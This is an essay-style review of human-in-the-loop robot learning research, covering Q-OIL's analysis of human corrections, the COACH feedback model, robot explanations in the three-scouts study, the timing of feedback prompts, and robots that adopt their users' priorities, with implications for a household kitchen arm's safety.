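In *Q-OIL* (November 2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues had eight people with experience of steering robots each supervise a simulated arm during HIL-SERL training on three tasks. Together, the participants produced about 40,000 steps of corrections. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade the actions. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. By the same estimates, the average corrective action would have made the task take about three times as long as the best action. Thirty percent of the takeovers moved the robot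 farther from its goal.

Participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest action was a poor predictor of when they would. This may partly reflect the study's procedure, in which participants intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The researchers' best model predicted 61 percent of the interventions, but only 17.5 percent of its predictions were correct.

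Given these findings, treating corrections as safety labels is risky. The Blocker in the Atari experiment learned to treat every intervention as a sign of catastrophe, which was reasonable because the person intervened for no other reason. In HIL-SERL, the same mouse movement can mean that the arm is about to hit something, that the operator is impatient, or that the operator would have gripped the object from the other side. A Blocker trained on such data would learn to block harmless hesitation and to allow any danger the operator had overlooked. The operator's own movements might not be safe either.

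But the study's grades measure how quickly an action leads to success, so they don't show that people are poor judges of danger. Pulling the robot's arm away from a child loses time, and the reference policy would probably grade that correction as a mistake. A better design would have a stop button for danger and the mouse for help, and would train the Blocker only on the button presses. The Road Runner result suggests that checking those labels afterward would be worth the time.

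Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a method for learning from ordinary help that tolerates mistakes in the corrections. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions a person took during a correction, so the robot explores them without having to copy them. A separate value estimate, based only on the task reward, keeps the bonus from making the robot favor its own mistake before the takeover. On three tasks with a physical arm, the method raised success rates by 10 to 50 percent over other methods. In simulation, imitation did nearly as well when the corrections were perfect but fell behind when they were not.

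Disagreement about values is harder to handle this way. Suppose one parent lets the kitchen arm carry a knife across the room and the other always stops it. A Blocker trained on both parents' decisions would receive contradictory labels. Saunders and colleagues set their Blocker to stop even moderately suspicious actions, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. In the kitchen, a Blocker with that setting would stop the arm, as the stricter parent does. This is sensible for knives, but a robot that obeys every household member's veto may do very little. The engineer who picks the setting would also be choosing between the parents' views without knowing that they disagree.

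None of these studies tested a person who deliberately misleads the robot, and their methods offer little defense against one. HIL-SERL gives control to whoever holds the mouse and keeps that person's movements as examples. Q-OIL adds a bonus for these movements, which fades only as takeovers become rarer, so a saboteur could maintain it by continuing to take over. A limit on force would still apply, because the saboteur's commands pass through the same controller as the robot's own, but it would not stop someone from teaching the arm dangerous movements that need little force, such as handing over a knife blade first.

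## Does it help when the robot explains itself?

Some bad corrections come from people who don't know what the robot has learned. Gu and colleagues call this problem "transparency" and list it among their open challenges. They propose that robots explain their decisions and reveal their internal state, for instance with a hesitant gesture when unsure. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 found that such messages improve people's teaching, but neither measured whether the messages prevent harm.

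### Praise depends on what the robot did before

Gu and colleagues base their case for transparency partly on an experiment with a virtual dog. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train the dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing a green area. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). But the researchers had programmed all the dog's movements in advance. In the first two rounds, one group's dog walked straight through the green area, another's took an unnecessary detour around it, and a third's took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the detour.

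People rewarded the first step of that detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. The step earned an average of 9.8 points from people whose dog had been crossing the green area, −18.3 from people whose dog had taken the detour before, and −10.8 from people whose dog had taken the best route.

Many learning methods assume that the same action in the same situation always earns about the same feedback. Suppose the kitchen arm can hand over a mug in three ways. It can swing the mug past the person's face, stop it close to the face, or bring it low to the hand, and the person values these movements at 0, 5 and 10 points. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what RL researchers call the advantage of an action:

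A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of action a in state s, and V is the value of what the robot usually does in that state. The rating of each movement then depends on the arm's current habit:

| The arm's habit | Rating for "past the face" | Rating for "close to the face" | Rating for "low to the hand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the face | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Close to the face | −5 | 0 | +5 |
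| Low to the hand | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose a program treats ratings as fixed rewards and remembers only the latest one for each movement. While the arm still swings mugs past the person's face, it tries stopping close to the face and receives +5. Then it tries the low movement, receives +10 and adopts it. Once this is the arm's habit, the person sees no reason to keep praising it, and the rating drops to 0. Stopping close to the face now has the highest recorded rating, so the arm switches to that worse movement. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of unlearning in TAMER, an earlier method that picks the action with the highest predicted rating.

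Their own method, COACH, treats a rating as a comparison with the robot's current behavior. A positive rating makes an action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still learn poorly, but proved that a modified version converges for three types of feedback, including the comparative type in the table.

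A better algorithm can therefore solve part of the problem without any explanation from the robot. But the person's comparison still depends on knowing what the robot usually does, which people normally have to work out by watching. Someone who wrongly believes that the arm still swings mugs past people's faces will praise it for stopping close to a face. An explanation could correct that belief. The dog experiment did not test this because the dog gave no explanations.

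### Three scouts and their commander

The framework's main precedent, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), did test explanations, using a browser game. Each participant commanded three simulated scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold. Only the participant knew how much each goal counted, in percentages that added up to 100. The scouts started with 25 percent for each goal. In every round, each scout proposed a path, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

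The scouts inferred the percentages from these answers. They assumed that a commander accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / (exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀))

where θ is their current estimate of the four percentages, f₁ the expected results for the four goals with the proposed path, f₀ the expected results without it, and β a measure of how reliably people pick the better option. Suppose a path collects gold but costs time, and the two effects cancel out at 25 percent each. The scouts then expect the commander to accept it half the time. If the commander rejects it, they raise their estimate for time and lower the one for gold. They also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, so the scouts gave extra weight to what set the chosen combination apart from the other seven.

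Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. The first saw only the proposed paths. The second also read a short reason for each path, for example that it was among the best for saving time. The third read the same short reasons and a fuller account of each path's costs and the changes in the scouts' estimates. The scouts planned and learned in the same way in every group, so any difference in what the scouts learned had to come from people's answers. The researchers removed 19 participants for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, which left 45 people per group for the analysis.

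The researchers measured success by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one. Leaving ties aside, the scouts put 60 percent of the pairs of goals in the right order without explanations (a rank correlation of 0.2), 70 percent with brief explanations (0.4) and 75 percent with full ones (0.5). Guessing would get 50 percent right (a correlation of 0). The gap between the groups with and without explanations appeared in the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end, so further rounds of feedback did not make up for the missing explanations.

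This is good evidence that a robot's messages can improve what it learns from people. It also suggests that the messages should be short. The scouts' learning did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, but the game took 32.3 minutes on average with full explanations, 22.5 with brief ones and 20.8 with none. Gu and colleagues argue that two-way feedback saves human time, but in this game explanations added time, though brief ones added less than two minutes.

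Participants who read the full explanations made the best guesses about what the scouts currently believed, but they did not give clearly better feedback. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may have left people too little attention to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting was too crude a way to express what they knew. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simulations without human participants. The most rational simulated teacher was the quickest to form an accurate picture of the robot's beliefs, but the robot ended up more certain of the goal of a somewhat less rational teacher, whose choices revealed more about it.

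The brief explanations may have helped by saying whether a path saved time, which is hard to tell from a line on a map, rather than by revealing how the scouts reasoned. If so, the kitchen arm would do better to announce "faster route, passes over the table" than to describe how it weighed its options.

The study shows little about safety. Yuan and colleagues found no difference in trust between the groups, and they point out that the scouts were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and always reached their destination. They left the question of whether better-aligned scouts perform better to future work.

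### Showing a teacher what the arm has learned

A small experiment with a physical arm suggests the same. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) had 12 people teach the arm to put the legs on a chair. Whenever the arm made a mistake, they could move it to the right position by hand. The arm's program trained several versions of the policy on these corrections and treated the policy as uncertain wherever the versions disagreed.

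Every participant taught the arm under three conditions. In one, they only watched it move. In another, a screen marked the point the arm was heading for, in green if the program's confidence was high and in red if it was low. In the third, an augmented-reality headset displayed the points in the room, and a wristband tightened when the arm approached a low-confidence point.

People who only watched the arm misjudged which chair leg it was reaching for 35 percent of the time, and wrongly corrected it. No one made this mistake with the screen or the headset. The arm also learned to place the legs more accurately with either display, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. However, several participants preferred the screen because the headset was heavy.

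This is a clear benefit, because a well-meant correction for the wrong task gives the robot misleading data. But the researchers measured errors in position, not accidents. The warning signal can also fail, because all versions of the policy learn from the same corrections and can agree on a wrong movement. The marker then turns green and the wristband stays slack. The marker's position still shows the person where the arm is about to go, so showing the robot's target is safer than showing only its confidence.

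In the wider literature, Habibian and colleagues found that people tend to teach a robot better and trust it more when it communicates its learning, and that people and robots adapt to each other. They also report that richer signals can take more mental effort to process, which fits the long games in Yuan and colleagues' third group. They do not claim that communication always increases trust, and they write that current robots can still confuse or mislead people. More trust helps only if the robot deserves it, because a person who trusts the arm will probably watch it less closely.

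They also describe a conflict between saving people labor and keeping them informed about the robot. People learn a lot about a robot by teaching it, so a robot that needs less teaching gives them fewer chances to notice what it has misunderstood. The systems that cut human control to about 1 percent of training could reduce those chances, and explanations might then have to supply what operators used to learn by teaching.

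### Should the robot ask, or should people speak up?

Gu and colleagues also want the robot to ask people questions. One experiment suggests that the timing of such questions matters. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort objects in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones away. To prevent collisions, the robot stopped when it came within one meter of anyone. Participants pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to rate whether it kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

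People who were prompted for ratings gave an average of 9.2 each, compared with 5.2 for those who volunteered them, and the researchers found no sign that prompting took more mental effort. But 93 percent of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78 percent of the volunteered ones. The volunteered ratings also agreed better with people's answers to a questionnaire after the session about how safe they had felt. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from 0.13 to 1.9 on the statistical model's scale, so the effect is probably real but may be small. There was weaker evidence that volunteered ratings were also more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting the person.

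The study's design may have made the prompts look worse than they need to be. They appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a favorable mood. The researchers also asked whether the distance was "sufficient", which it technically always was because the robot stopped automatically. They did not train a robot on the ratings, so it is unknown whether the ratings people volunteered would have led to safer behavior.

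The result counts against asking on a fixed schedule, which Gu and colleagues do not recommend. The program by Frye and Feige asked when its surroundings were unfamiliar, and a robot could also ask right after it had come too close to someone. But a person may feel uneasy about a movement that the robot has made hundreds of times and has no reason to ask about. People therefore need to be able to complain at any time. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four other participants because they had given no feedback. A robot that relied only on complaints would learn nothing from people like them, so robots should also ask when they are unsure.

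Evidence of this kind is still rare. Coroiu and colleagues also screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and found 20 that reported experiments in which robots learned from human feedback and researchers measured effects on both the robot and the person. Satisfaction was the most common psychological measure. Only one study measured how safe people felt, and only one measured trust. Four looked at robot behavior that affects physical safety, such as collisions.

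### When the robot adopts its user's values

If communication works, the robot learns what its user cares about, but it isn't obvious that the robot should then act on those priorities. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with a simulated military mission. At each site, a robot advises a person whether to send in an armored vehicle first, which protects the person but takes time. The two may weigh health against time differently. When threats were rare, the simulated people trusted the robot even if its priorities differed from theirs. When threats were common, they lost much of their trust in a robot that had different priorities.

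The researchers then had 24 students complete three missions with 40 sites each, of which 23 contained threats. Students' trust in a robot that adopted their priorities averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their trust averaged 0.42 when the robot kept its own priorities, or 0.45 if it also learned the student's priorities but did not use them in its advice. Students followed the adapting robot's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and reported a lower workload. But their results did not improve significantly, even though the researchers scored each mission by the student's own priorities.

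Bhat and colleagues explain that the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way whatever the robot recommended. The adapting robot mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. This makes the robot pleasant to work with but does not by itself make anyone safer. If the person in the kitchen is impatient, an arm that adopts their priorities will hurry too.

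In one of the simulations, trust was low even when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The simulated person judged each piece of advice by its outcome, so a precaution seemed like a waste of time when no threat appeared. People may judge a kitchen arm the same way. If it slows down for a child who then stays where she is, the person waiting for the mug sees only the delay. An arm that learns from complaints about these delays would gradually give up a useful precaution. This is a reason to keep the most important limits in a safety filter that user feedback cannot change.

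### From teaching to working together

In the collaboration stage, people are the robot's partners as well as its teachers. Gu and colleagues found three weak spots in the research they reviewed. A study led by Kshirsagar, who also co-wrote the framework, found that some robots that had learned to hand over objects did poorly at positions they had not practiced. In another study, a robot learned to anticipate its partner's actions in a packaging task, but the researchers had tailored the reward closely to that task and had not tested the robot in the real world or with new people. The third weak spot concerned programs that learn teamwork by playing games with copies of themselves. A method called Fictitious Co-Play prepares them for human partners by having them also play with a varied group of other programs and earlier versions of those programs, but its developers had tested it only in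 a virtual game.

The review by Coroiu and colleagues gives a partial picture of developments since then. It covers only robots that learn from human feedback, so better handovers or packaging robots may have come from other methods. Ten of its 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit people representative of the intended users. Researchers collected the feedback in computer simulations or mock-ups.

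The physical experiments of 2026 also did not include this kind of collaboration. One arm stopped in time for people but was not learning, while the arms that did learn worked under a supervisor rather than with a partner who shared the task. These results do not show that any of the three gaps has closed. For handovers, a convincing test would train a robot with one group of people and then have it pass objects to strangers of different heights, both sitting and standing. If half of the strangers heard a short announcement before each movement, and the researchers counted unwanted contacts as well as successful handovers, the test would also show whether explanations make the robot safer.
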